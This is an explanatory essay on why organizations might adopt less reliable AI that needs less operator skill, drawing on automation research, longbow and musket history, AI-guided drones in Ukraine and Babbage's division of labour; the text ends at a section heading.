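# Adopting less reliable AI because it cuts the skill needed to operate it

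## Why an organization might choose the less reliable system

Since the Industrial Revolution, employers have used machines to redesign work so that less skilled people can replace skilled ones. Economists and sociologists call this deskilling. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends the practice to jobs such as reading X-rays, writing software and answering customers' questions. An organization may accept a system that makes more mistakes than an expert if people with little training can run it, since experts cost a lot, take years to train and are sometimes impossible to hire.

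Two claims about adopting less reliable AI need separate evidence. The first is that organizations will accept more errors from a system if it takes less skill to operate. The second is that once they have made that trade, the people left in charge of the system know too little to catch its mistakes. Either claim could be true without the other. A clinic might buy a mediocre diagnostic tool for its nurses but keep oversight intact by still sending every result to a specialist. A bank might install software that is more accurate than its own analysts, lay the analysts off, and have nobody left who can recognize the software's rare failures.

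Reliability here means how often a system gives a correct result in actual use, including on repeated tries and in unusual cases.

### Operating skill and checking skill

Operating skill is what a person must know to get a result from a system, and checking skill is what they must know to recognize and fix a wrong result. In manual work the two mostly go together, so a bookkeeper who can add up a ledger can usually find the mistake in someone else's. With AI, a person can have operating skill without checking skill. Anyone can ask a chatbot for an employment contract in one sentence, but judging whether a court would enforce the termination clause takes about as much legal knowledge as it did before.

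Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this split formally by giving each worker one number for how efficiently she does the task herself and another for how well she detects a machine's errors. Without AI, only her efficiency affects what her employer gets from her, because there is no machine output to check. With AI, her ability to detect errors largely determines whether her results improve or get worse.

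Crowston and Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, break work with generative AI into steps. A person assesses the task, writes a prompt (the instruction to the model), judges the output, and then accepts it, edits it or tries again. Prompting is a separate skill, but a designer can remove the need for it by writing the prompts in advance or drawing them from data already on file. A designer can do much less to reduce the skill needed for judging and editing, which depend on knowledge of the subject.

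How much an AI system reduces the skill needed to operate it depends on its output. In one experiment that Crowston and Bolici review, 50 people who were not programmers used a language model to reproduce a web page, and 95% of them finished in about the same time as professionals. They could check the result by looking at it, so the system reduced both the skill needed to make the page and the skill needed to check it. Another study in their review covered software that proposed codes for medical records. The coders had to reject the false suggestions, and those with more experience of the task did so faster and gained more from the software.

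People sometimes turn to AI because they lack the knowledge they would need to check its answers. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) calls this the "expertise paradox". The researchers in that study found AI most useful in fields outside their own, where they were least able to verify its output. They could at least draw on expertise in a neighboring field, which a true novice lacks.

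Telling people to check AI output does not make up for a lack of skill. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying AI output, while fewer reported getting better at judging whether it was accurate. These are self-reports, so they probably overstate the habit of checking most of all. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice provide more objective measurements. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which inexperienced mammogram readers were right only 19.8% of the time when the supposed AI was wrong, compared with 45.5% for very experienced readers.

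### What happens to people who watch machines

In supervisory control, a machine acts while a person watches and intervenes when needed. Pilots using an autopilot are the standard example. As *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* explains, monitoring requires constant attention to rare and unpredictable events, and several studies suggest that people cannot sustain this for hours. High reliability makes monitoring even harder, because operators of a system that fails once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance that it will fail.

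Automation complacency is checking a machine less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Checking a very good machine less often can be sensible, so *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as monitoring that falls below a normative rate and leads to failures. It notes that researchers have observed complacency in experts as well as novices. A standard review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

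Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a formal definition in which people use the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both errors. Participants overlooked prescribing mistakes when the software gave no alert, and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Hospitals want the software because it sharply reduced mistakes when its alerts were correct.

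People also rely on machines too little. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give better results. It is a form of what human-factors researchers call disuse of automation, which *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* contrasts with misuse, or relying on a machine too much. An organization whose staff reject a system's advice pays for the system and gets little from it.

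Skill loss is the decline of a trained person's ability through lack of practice. It differs from deskilling, which is a change in the job, and it can happen even when the employer keeps all its experts. Crowston and Bolici cite a company whose accounting software had automated so much that its accountants could no longer carry out one of their own processes without it. The problem became apparent when the company switched to a less automated package.

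### A simple cost comparison

A rough formula shows when an adopter would prefer the less reliable option:

> Cost per case = labor and training + (error rate after checking × loss per error × share of the loss the adopter bears)

The following numbers are invented. An expert costs 100 per case and errs in 5% of cases. A novice with AI costs 20. The AI errs in 12% of cases and the novice corrects a quarter of those errors, leaving errors in 9% of cases.

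Suppose each error causes a loss of 1,000 and the adopter bears all of it. The expert costs 150 per case, with 100 for labor and 50 for expected errors. The novice with AI costs 110, with 20 for labor and 90 for expected errors. The adopter can rationally choose the novice with AI to save 40 per case, even though that option makes nearly twice as many mistakes. If each error costs 3,000, the expert costs 250 and the novice with AI costs 290, so the adopter keeps the expert. The two options cost the same when each error costs 2,000, because the four extra errors per hundred cases then offset the 80 per case saved on labor.

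If the adopter bears only half of the 3,000, and patients, customers or bystanders bear the rest, the adopter's own costs are 175 for the expert and 155 for the novice with AI. It therefore picks the AI, although the total cost to everyone is still 290 with the AI and 250 with the expert.

| Loss per error and adopter's share | Expert | Novice with AI, catching a quarter of errors | Novice with AI, catching none |
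|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, adopter bears all | 150 | 110 | 140 |
| 3,000, adopter bears all | 250 | 290 | 380 |
| 3,000, adopter bears half | 175 | 155 | 200 |

The last column shows what happens if the novice catches nothing. At a loss of 1,000, the novice with AI costs 140 and is still cheaper than the expert. Checking saves this adopter only 30 per case, so it has no reason to spend more than that on it, and a manager looking for savings might reasonably cut it. When the adopter bears half of a 3,000 loss, the expert becomes the cheaper option, at 175 against 200 for the novice with AI. An adopter that assumed the novice would catch a quarter of the errors would have expected the AI option to cost 155, and would have chosen it even though it cost the adopter more.

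Even that correction disappears if the adopter bears a smaller share of the loss. An adopter that bears a third of the 3,000 faces the same private costs as in the first row, so it would choose the AI with no effective checking, at a total cost to everyone of 380 instead of 250.

### Why the catch rate moves

The share of errors caught is fixed in the example, but in practice it depends on how carefully workers choose to check, and their stakes differ from their employer's.

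In the model of Huang and colleagues, a worker who hands a task to AI can get a correct result in two ways. Either the AI is right, or it is wrong and the worker notices and then redoes the task successfully. In symbols, the chance of success is

$$p_a + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w$$

where $p_a$ is the AI's success rate, $p_w$ is the worker's own, and $\phi(s)$ is the chance of detecting an error with checking effort $s$. A novice loses out twice in the second term, since she detects fewer errors and repairs fewer of those she detects. Effort costs her time, with diminishing returns. In the authors' illustration, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, so she stops checking earlier than the institution would like.

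In the model, workers do the task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A small change in a worker's ability can cause a switch from careful manual work straight to unchecked delegation, and so can an improvement in the AI. As the AI improves, it becomes worthwhile for workers who are weak at checking to stop doing the task themselves, and results get worse if the AI is still less accurate than they were. The problem is harder to fix with training because the workers are not complacent or biased. They know the AI's error rate and respond sensibly to their own incentives.

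Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician from a set of diagnostic readings. A case counted as a success if all 14 conditions matched the expert labels. Over 38 cases, the clinician alone succeeded in 17 (44.7%), the AI alone in 14 (36.8%), and the clinician with AI in 15 (39.5%). With AI, the clinician's average time per case fell by about a third. According to the fitted model, most of the remaining time went on checking, yet the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. The clinician was thus faster but slightly less accurate with AI, though Huang and colleagues offer the exercise as an illustration of method, and one clinician's results on 38 cases can't support firm conclusions about clinicians in general.

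*Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how much time a worker spends checking an AI's output. The lower the error rate she expects, the less she checks, and below some threshold she does not check at all. When workers know the true error rate and still find checking worthwhile, a more accurate AI saves them time but does not reduce the mistakes that get through, because they check less. Underestimating the error rate does more harm than overestimating it. Under the paper's formula, believing the rate to be half its true value produces a loss of 0.31 in the model's units, compared with 0.19 for believing it to be double. The paper tests some of its predictions on AI reviewers, so it remains unclear how closely human workers fit the model.

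An adopter cannot measure the AI's error rate in a trial, multiply it by the rate at which the trial's attentive staff catch errors, and expect the result to last.

### What the formula leaves out

Experts may be unavailable at any price. For a rural clinic without a radiologist, the alternative to a novice using AI is no reading at all, so a 9% error rate may look very good. The formula also omits delay. An expert's accurate answer is worth little if it arrives after the decision has been made.

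A lower cost per case also lets an organization handle more cases. With the invented numbers, a labor budget of 1,000 buys 10 expert cases, of which 9.5 are right on average, or 50 cases from novices with AI, of which 45.5 are right and 4.5 are wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the additional cases needed doing and who bears the consequences of nine times as many errors. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) distinguishes automation driven by cost from automation that lets an organization do work it could previously do only on a smaller scale. The added volume can also exceed what people can check. MIT Sloan reports in an article on the economics of verification that AI systems produce more code than any individual can realistically audit, and that the code often ships anyway.

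Managers may also want to depend less on skilled staff, who can quit, bargain or refuse. This motive is central to the long dispute over deskilling. Crowston and Bolici expect the temptation to hire less skilled workers and cut training to be strongest in jobs with high turnover, such as customer support. They add that managers tend to underestimate the expertise their employees' work requires. If so, managers will put too low an error rate into any comparison like the one above, which will bias the result toward the machine.

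*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* lists a pathway in which organizations roll back or redesign automation once quality falls below an acceptable threshold. That option may not last, because it is useful only while the organization can still find people able to do the work. Crowston and Bolici ask who will learn the answers to new questions once no experts are doing the task.

### So-so automation

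The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so" automation for technology that displaces workers while raising productivity only a little. Automation lowers demand for labor by taking tasks away from workers. It can also make production cheaper, and the resulting expansion raises demand for labor in the tasks that machines have not taken over. So-so automation displaces workers but barely produces the expansion that would compensate for it.

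The cost comparison shows how this could happen. If the novice with AI cost 55 per case instead of 20, the total at a loss of 1,000 would be 145, against 150 for the expert. The adopter would switch to save 5, and an expert would lose work that paid 100. If the novice with AI costs the original 20 and the adopter bears half of a 3,000 loss, the outcome is worse than so-so, because the switch raises total costs by 40 per case.

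Acemoglu's own example, in another article from MIT Sloan, is Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant. Delays and malfunctions followed, and Elon Musk later admitted the mistake. Tesla had good reason to notice the delays because it suffered them itself. A so-so system could last much longer if its errors affected outsiders instead.

### Less reliable at which tasks?

The claim that organizations choose less reliable AI applies only where the AI is less accurate than the experts it replaces. AI now matches or beats experts on many tasks, and an organization that replaces experts on those tasks gives up no accuracy. A claim that an AI system is less reliable therefore needs evidence from current models on the specific task. The claim about oversight may apply even where AI is as accurate as experts.

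Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanity's First Exam* that models have reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a programming contest and contributed to major results in mathematics, but still fail at things most people find easy. One of their questions shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

The benchmark tested 18 models on 544 questions, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and 100% when they had several tries and needed only one success. When they had to be right every time, across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

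The authors built the test to find failures. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores don't indicate error rates in ordinary office work. The gap between the single-try score and the consistent one is more useful to an adopter. A company that tries a system on a sample case and gets the right answer will naturally conclude that the system can handle similar cases. On this test, that conclusion would be wrong for about one family in seven with the best models available.

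A novice could also check the answers to these questions by counting the mugs. On a task that takes training, she could not detect the same inconsistency, and the adopter would need experts to measure it.

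## Muskets and guided drones: weapons that need less training

Between the late Middle Ages and the seventeenth century, European armies replaced bows with crossbows and guns. The usual explanation is that an archer needed years of practice with the English longbow, while a recruit could learn to fire a musket in weeks. On this account, commanders accepted a slower and less accurate weapon because far more men could use it. Neither the longbow nor the musket was automated, so the case is evidence only about whether organizations will accept a less reliable tool because it is easier to use.

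### What archers and musketeers could do

The bow's clearest advantage was its rate of fire. DeVries, in *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs*, cites a figure of ten flights of arrows a minute. A soldier with a matchlock, a gun fired with a smoldering cord, managed one or two shots in that time. DeVries questions, however, whether archery decided the battles that English armies won with it.

Weapons and Warfare, a history website, puts the longbow's range at 200 to 240 yards. According to The Independent, the British army's common musket still had an effective range of only 100 to 150 yards in 1846. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because an arrow can fly much farther than the distance at which an archer can hit a man.

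Accuracy is harder to settle because most of the witnesses were arguing for one weapon over the other. Sir John Smythe defended the bow in *Certain Discourses* (1590). In a passage that Linguistic DNA reproduces, a writer who appears to be Smythe claims that 10,000 shots from light matchlocks at 180 to 240 paces would hit fewer than ten archers. Humfrey Barwick, a veteran who had grown up shooting the longbow, wrote a pamphlet to refute Smythe. He held that the musket had greater range, accuracy and lethality, according to *A Brief Discourse by Humfrey Barwick* (2015), a page on the blog Bow vs. Musket. Another veteran, Sir Roger Williams, wrote in his *Briefe Discourse of Warre* (1590) that he would rather have 500 musketeers than 1,500 archers.

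Modern writers disagree almost as widely. Chenevix Trench, in *From Arquebus to Rifle*, maintains that gunmakers needed three centuries to match the longbow, but he concedes that there are few reliable statistics on the longbow's accuracy. *Musketeers Were Not Easier to Train than Archers* (2017), a blog post by a man who shoots both weapons, reports that he is more accurate with a musket, even after many thousands of shots with bows. It says a musket can consistently hit a man-sized target at up to 50 or 80 yards.

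The musket was a much stronger weapon than the bow against armor. A heavy musket ball left the barrel with more than ten times the energy of an arrow, though it lost speed quickly in flight. An army facing men in steel breastplates could therefore prefer the musket for its performance alone.

### How long the training took

There is good evidence that archery took years to master. The Tudor bishop Hugh Latimer recalled getting bigger bows as he grew older and stronger. Skeletons from the *Mary Rose*, a warship that sank in 1545, have abnormally developed shoulder blades, which researchers attribute to long practice with heavy bows.

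The evidence that musketeers trained quickly is much weaker. Bow vs. Musket traces the idea to the historian Michael Roberts in the 1950s and reports that no English writer in the sixteenth-century debate listed quick or cheap training among the gun's advantages. Several wrote the opposite. Barwick thought a pikeman would be better trained after six days than a musketeer after sixty. Captain Yorke, writing from the siege of Rouen in 1593, suggested giving pikes and bows to the army's laborers because men could use them without being taught. Robert Barret's 1598 dialogue *The Theorike and Practike of Moderne VVarres* reserves pikes and guns for trained men and leaves bows to everyone else.

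A musketeer had to handle loose gunpowder while holding a cord that burned at both ends. At the siege of Leith in 1559, a poorly trained man reached for powder with his cord still lit, and the explosion killed and injured more men than the fighting did. Musketeers also had to keep their places in a formation, step forward to fire, and march back through the ranks to reload. Archers did not need most of this drill.

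The two accounts are easier to reconcile given who paid for the practice. English law required men to practice archery on Sundays and holidays at their own expense, and the Crown could collect fines from those who did not. For musket training, the government had to pay for wages, instructors and powder. A 1567 plan to train 4,000 men with matchlocks, which the Crown never carried out, would have cost £16,656 a year, or a little over £4 per man. That was about 125 days' wages for an ordinary worker, who earned eight pence a day.

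Archers were therefore cheap for the government because their households had already paid for the skill, which is the reverse of the usual story. In terms of the earlier cost comparison, the adopter chose the new weapon even though it did not bear the main cost of the expert. The blog's author later conceded in a comment that his title should have said musketeers were not *cheaper* to train, and agreed that accuracy comes sooner with a musket.

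A reader of the blog suggested a plausible compromise. Training a musketeer to be more of a help than a danger to his own side might take as long as training a passable archer, but the musketeer would then have little left to learn, while the archer would keep improving for years. If so, the gun reduced the value of exceptional skill more than it reduced the minimum training needed.

### Other reasons to give up the bow

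Some historians attribute the switch from bows to guns to a shortage of archers. A national muster in 1522 showed that their numbers were falling, and Henry VIII responded by reissuing old laws requiring archery practice. The spread of sheep farming and severe outbreaks of disease in the 1540s and 1550s reduced the supply further. Archery took a decade to learn, so these losses were hard to reverse, and training time may therefore be part of the explanation. Barret, however, has his captain argue that guns would beat even the archers of the old days. Williams added that archers lost the strength to draw their bows after a few months in the field, which would have been a problem however many archers England had.

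Bows were cheaper than guns, which used up powder and lead at every practice. The difference in cost helps explain why England kept its archers so long, but not why it gave them up.

In *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption* (2015), economists Douglas Allen and Peter Leeson offer a political explanation for an earlier choice, between the longbow and the crossbow. They point out that only England made the longbow a mainstay of its army, while France and Scotland kept to the crossbow, which they consider inferior. A ruler who wanted longbowmen had to train large numbers of his subjects, and the weapon was cheap and easy to make, so ambitious nobles could recruit those subjects for a rebellion. They argue that only England was stable enough to run that risk.

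This motive differs from saving on training. The ruler rejects the better weapon because too many people would be good with it, much as a manager might avoid depending on staff who can refuse to work. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Security Trade-offs in the Longbow vs. Crossbow Decision* (2016) doubted the claim that England was stable, with some reason, since English nobles deposed kings in 1327, 1399 and 1461. Scotland also counts against the theory. In 1424 its parliament ordered all males to take up archery from the age of 12, with a sheep as the fine for not practicing, and a king afraid of his subjects' archery is unlikely to have asked for that. The law did not produce an English-style force of archers, which suggests that Scotland may have lacked the means to create the skill, whatever its kings feared.

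The argument also does not carry over easily to England's later change from bows to guns. Henry VIII's government required its subjects to practice with bows and restricted their possession of guns. Whether it feared revolt or the hazard of untrained men with guns, it wanted to keep the newer weapon out of most people's hands.

Similar doubts arise outside England. Ostrowski says there is minimal to nonexistent evidence for why the Muscovite cavalry changed from bows to carbines and pistols. The longbow case is poor support for the claim that armies knowingly accept a worse weapon to save on training, because the gun was probably better at what Elizabethan commanders most wanted, and its users needed less skill at aiming but more drill.

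### Adoption-capacity theory

Political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory explains which countries and groups adopt a new method of fighting by comparing what the method requires with what each of them has. He developed the theory first in his dissertation, *The diffusion of military power*, and then in a book of the same name (2010).

One requirement is money, which Horowitz calls financial intensity. It depends on the cost of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The other is organizational capital, an organization's capacity to change its training, structure and habits to use a new technology. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of the book, mentions changes in recruiting, training and operations. Horowitz estimates organizational capital from how narrowly an organization defines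 its main task, how much it spends on experiments and how old it is. He expects old organizations with a fixed idea of their job to find change hardest.

The two requirements together give four predictions:

| Money needed | Organizational change needed | Who adopts, and how fast | Horowitz's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Very few, slowly | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Rich states, as they can afford it | Nuclear weapons |
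| Low | High | Flexible newcomers, while established organizations lag | Suicide bombing |
| Low | Low | Many, quickly, so early adopters soon lose their lead | |

Those who cannot adopt an innovation can look for a countermeasure, ally with someone who has it, or stay neutral.

Training is only one part of organizational change in Horowitz's theory, so the following predictions about weapons that need less of it are inferences, not his findings. At a given price, a weapon that needs less training should spread faster and to more armies. Armies with neither experts nor schools to train them should gain the most. An army that already has experts gains less, and those experts have a reason to resist the weapon.

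The inference holds only if the weapon does not create other demands that cancel the saving in training. The musket did create such demands, because it replaced practice that households paid for with drill that the state had to organize and finance. The theory would therefore predict slow adoption in a country whose old system worked and cost little. England fits this prediction, since Smythe was still drilling archers in Essex in the 1590s, when the Spanish army in the Netherlands had almost forgotten the bow.

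### Drones and the skill that remains

In an exchange with Horowitz on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international relations, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli object to his use of an organization's age to measure its flexibility. They consider size a better measure. The choice of measure matters because the theory's main example of a cheap but disruptive innovation is suicide bombing, and its account of suicide bombing depends on correctly identifying which groups were flexible.

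In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, Gilli and Gilli also challenge the assumption that military hardware spreads easily, arguing that a drone force needs industry, communications and bases as well as aircraft. *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* adds that it needs people experienced in coordinating large numbers of advanced systems. They concluded that drones were unlikely to redistribute military power. In *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), they also argued that even basic countermeasures, such as rifle fire and off-the-shelf software, could defeat the drones of the time.

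The war in Ukraine is evidence against the first of these forecasts. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024. By September 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, was saying that drones accounted for over 95% of strikes (Thomas 2026). Fedorov was campaigning for an "Army of Robots", so he had a reason to give a high number, but even a much lower one would show that a country can fight a major war with cheap drones. Gilli and Gilli were thinking of large aircraft such as the American Global Hawk, which need far more support.

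The point about countermeasures in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) has held up much better. The paper describes air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. Drones are vulnerable to air defenses and jamming, so a force will lose its drones if it lacks the skill to hide its own equipment and locate the enemy's. In Ukraine, most attacks by small drones fail, and jamming is a major reason.

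In *Military Power* (2004), political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that how armies use their forces explains victory and defeat since 1900 better than their numbers or technology do. Soldiers can survive very lethal firepower if they disperse, use cover and coordinate different kinds of weapons. Soldiers who don't do this suffer heavy losses, and each improvement in weapons widens the gap between the two groups. If Biddle is right, a drone that anyone can fly removes the need for flight training, but its operators must still learn how to avoid being found and killed.

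The organization also has a lot to learn. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), introduced its April 2026 panel *Adapting Under Fire* by describing a country that changes its tactics, doctrine and technology almost in real time. The Australian Army Research Centre considers the ability to design, build, field and adapt drones quickly central to success in battle, and says other countries have been slow to learn the lessons. In Horowitz's terms, drones that are cheap per unit still require a lot of organizational capital.

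### What the guidance software does

The drones discussed here are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Many carry explosives and destroy themselves on impact. Bondar's 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers.

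Flying a drone by hand is difficult. The pilot controls its tilt, turn and thrust directly, without the stabilization that keeps a consumer drone level, and the video can arrive two or three seconds late. Near the target, enemy jammers may cut the radio link, and hills and buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. A moving target is even harder to hit, because the pilot has to predict where it will be.

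The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target in the video and marks it. Guidance software then tracks the target on camera and steers the drone toward it for the last part of the flight, even if the link to the pilot fails. The pilot can make small corrections while the link lasts.

The pilot still decides what to attack. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) also lists identifying targets among the tasks left to the operator. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (September 2026), a Ukrainian news report on AI in drones and missiles, concluded that the technology still could not fully replace the operator.

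### Published hit rates and training times

Almost every available figure comes from people who use or sell the systems:

| Who or what is flying | Reported success rate | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Most pilots of small, cheap FPV drones, by hand | 10–15% | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| Highly skilled pilots, by hand | 30–50% | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| Drones with guidance | 70–80%, up from 10–20% | Several military organizations and companies, to CSIS |
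| One brigade with one company's guidance | 80%, up from 20% | The company's founder, to the Kyiv Independent |

The last row comes from the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, where Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, described the results as preliminary. His company's guidance modules cost roughly $70 each. In the same article, Bondar suspected that much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones came from marketing, since companies still need to sell products during a war.

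If these numbers are right, guidance makes an FPV drone more reliable than even a very good pilot. Bondar reports that units can often hit a target with one or two drones where they used to need eight or nine. That is roughly consistent with the success rates, since a unit would need about eight drones per hit on average at 12% and between one and two at 75%.

Other figures are less consistent. Bondar summarizes the improvement as a factor of three to four, but going from 10–20% to 70–80% is an improvement of between 3.5 and 8 times. The higher rate also suggests that pilots flying by hand lose surprisingly many drones in the final approach. Guidance helps only at the end, so if 75% of guided missions succeed, at least 75% of those drones must have reached the point where the pilot could mark a target. If pilots flying by hand get just as many drones that far but succeed in 12.5% of missions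 overall, they must lose about five out of every six in the final approach. Heavy jamming around targets could cause that. Or some interviewees may have counted guided attacks only from the moment the pilot marked the target, while counting manual missions from takeoff.

If commanders gave the scarce early guided drones to their best units, part of the difference in hit rates also reflects those units' skill. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Ukraine bought about 10,000 guided drones in 2024, or roughly 0.5% of its drones, although the true total may have been higher. Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

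Some users have been less impressed. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with vehicles moving over uneven ground. Several manufacturers, however, told CSIS that their systems could hit moving vehicles. These accounts describe different products, and the manufacturers have a commercial interest in theirs.

A hit is also less valuable if it lands in the wrong place. Bondar writes that guided drones strike within a "reasonable radius", so they will probably hit a tank but may miss its weak points, which a skilled pilot with a working link can aim for. If every hit by a pilot with a 40% success rate destroyed the tank, a guided drone with a 75% success rate would need to destroy it in just over half of its hits to do as well. Guidance may make a drone more likely to hit the tank but make each hit less likely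 to destroy it, and the published figures do not show which effect is larger.

According to the CSIS report, people can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to one day, whereas pilots used to need "extensive flight hours". This claim is based partly on a conversation with a military drone instructor. ZIR System, another maker of guidance kits, told CSIS that operators could learn the principles of its targeting system in a day and improve with practice.

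These times appear to cover only the automated functions. Elsewhere in the report, Bondar writes that learning to use those functions takes less than a day on average, and that drone schools teach them alongside manual flying. Someone with half an hour's instruction can mark a target and let the software guide the drone to it, but somebody still has to fly the drone to the right area through jamming and bad weather. A Ukrainian drone trainer interviewed in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) described a contest over radio frequencies in which operators exploit momentary gaps in the enemy's jamming. Russia also still invests in people. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) treats training as one of the core drivers of Russian drone development, alongside technology and partnerships.

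### Jamming or training?

Guidance software keeps working when the radio link fails, and it also makes the pilot's job easier. An army might want it for either reason. Fiber-optic drones help separate these reasons. They trail a thin cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam, but a person still flies them all the way to the target.

Many Ukrainian units now use drones guided by fiber-optic cable. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Vitaliy Goncharuk, an AI executive and former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia's decision to mass-produce fiber-optic drones had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting.

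The National Guard's choice of the cable over the software suggests that it was more concerned about jamming than about a shortage of trained pilots, because the cable reduces the skill a pilot needs by much less than the software does. This evidence is indirect, since a clear, steady picture also makes flying easier, and price and supply presumably influenced the decision too. Still, it is evidence against the view that Ukraine is interested in guidance mainly because it wants to do without skilled pilots.

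### Which pilot is the right comparison?

Ukraine has a severe shortage of people. The Kyiv Independent puts Russia's advantage in manpower at about three to one, and *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold. Officials told CSIS that they wanted to take soldiers out of direct combat altogether, which they regarded as a matter of survival.

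For a commander in that position, the right benchmark for a guided drone is the pilot who would otherwise fly the mission, not necessarily the best pilot. In a unit at full strength, the average pilot is a fair benchmark. After losses, the alternative is whoever can fill the empty place, and that person may never have flown a drone by hand. A guided drone with a 75% success rate succeeds nearly twice as often as a pilot at 40% and six times as often as one at 12.5%. Its advantage over an untrained replacement would be larger still if the replacement could also achieve 75% with it, but nobody has published a success rate for guided drones flown by such people.

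Training time affects both how good an army's pilots are and how many people it must keep in training. On average, the number in training equals the rate of losses multiplied by the length of the course. For example, a hypothetical force that loses 10 pilots a month and trains each replacement for three months needs 30 people in training. With a one-day course, it needs fewer than one. If the skill took ten years to learn, as a first-rate longbowman's did, the same losses would require 1,200 trainees. No army could run such a school during a war, which helps explain why English kings tried to get all men to practice in peacetime.

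A force that expects heavy losses can therefore be sensible to choose a less accurate weapon, even if that would be a poor choice in peacetime. But if an army stops training manual pilots because replacement soldiers do well enough with guided drones, it will have few people who can fly without the software when the enemy finds a way to fool it. Both sides in Ukraine use decoys and camouflage, and Bondar notes that developers must keep retraining target-recognition software in response. Teaching both methods, as the Ukrainian schools do, gives an army some protection when the software is fooled.

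The published success rates measure how often drones reached their targets, but not whether the pilots should have chosen those targets. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank from a person but could not distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. The operator has to make that judgment, often from a cheap analog camera's picture, and may be unable to reverse it once the link is gone. A short course on the guidance system does not teach operators how to make it. If the operator is wrong, the drone may work as designed, hit a civilian or someone on the operator's own side, and still count as a success.

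## Machine tools and the debate over deskilling

Twentieth-century factory managers left a better record of their motives than Tudor commanders did, and historians have closely studied how they automated machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal into parts. A skilled machinist used to control every cut. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to run the machines without a machinist's control, and industry adopted the more complicated and expensive one. Neither involved AI, since the machines only carried out recorded or written instructions.

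### Babbage's principle

The economic argument for such machines is much older. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), the English mathematician Charles Babbage described a saving that Adam Smith had missed. Smith thought that dividing a job made goods cheaper because workers became more dexterous, lost less time between tasks and had machines to help them. Babbage added that an employer who divides a job can buy exactly the skill that each step needs. If one person does the whole job, the employer must pay for the skill of the hardest step even during the easy ones.

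In his example, ten people shared the 7.7 hours of work needed to make a pound of pins. A boy earned 4½ pence a day, while the man who coated the pins with tin earned 72. The last column shows what the pins would cost if that man did all the work as fast as the specialists.

| Step | Hours per pound of pins | Labor cost when divided (pence) | Cost if the best-paid man does it (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|
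| Putting on the heads | 4.0 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
| Sticking the pins in paper | 2.1 | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| Sharpening the points | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| All other steps | 1.3 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| Total | 7.7 | 12.9 | 46.1 |

The undivided job costs about 3.6 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the first two steps, which take four-fifths of the time but need only low-paid workers. Sharpening takes skill, so dividing the job saves almost nothing on that step.

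Babbage thought the principle applied equally to mental work. After the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous set of mathematical tables for the government. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight good calculators turned them into numbers, and 60 to 80 other people did the additions and subtractions. Nine-tenths of the third group knew no other arithmetic, yet Babbage reports that they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. Prony also had two workshops do the same calculations separately, and the second group could verify the results without redoing them. He reduced the skill needed to do most of the work, but he kept people with the skill to check it.

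### Braverman's thesis

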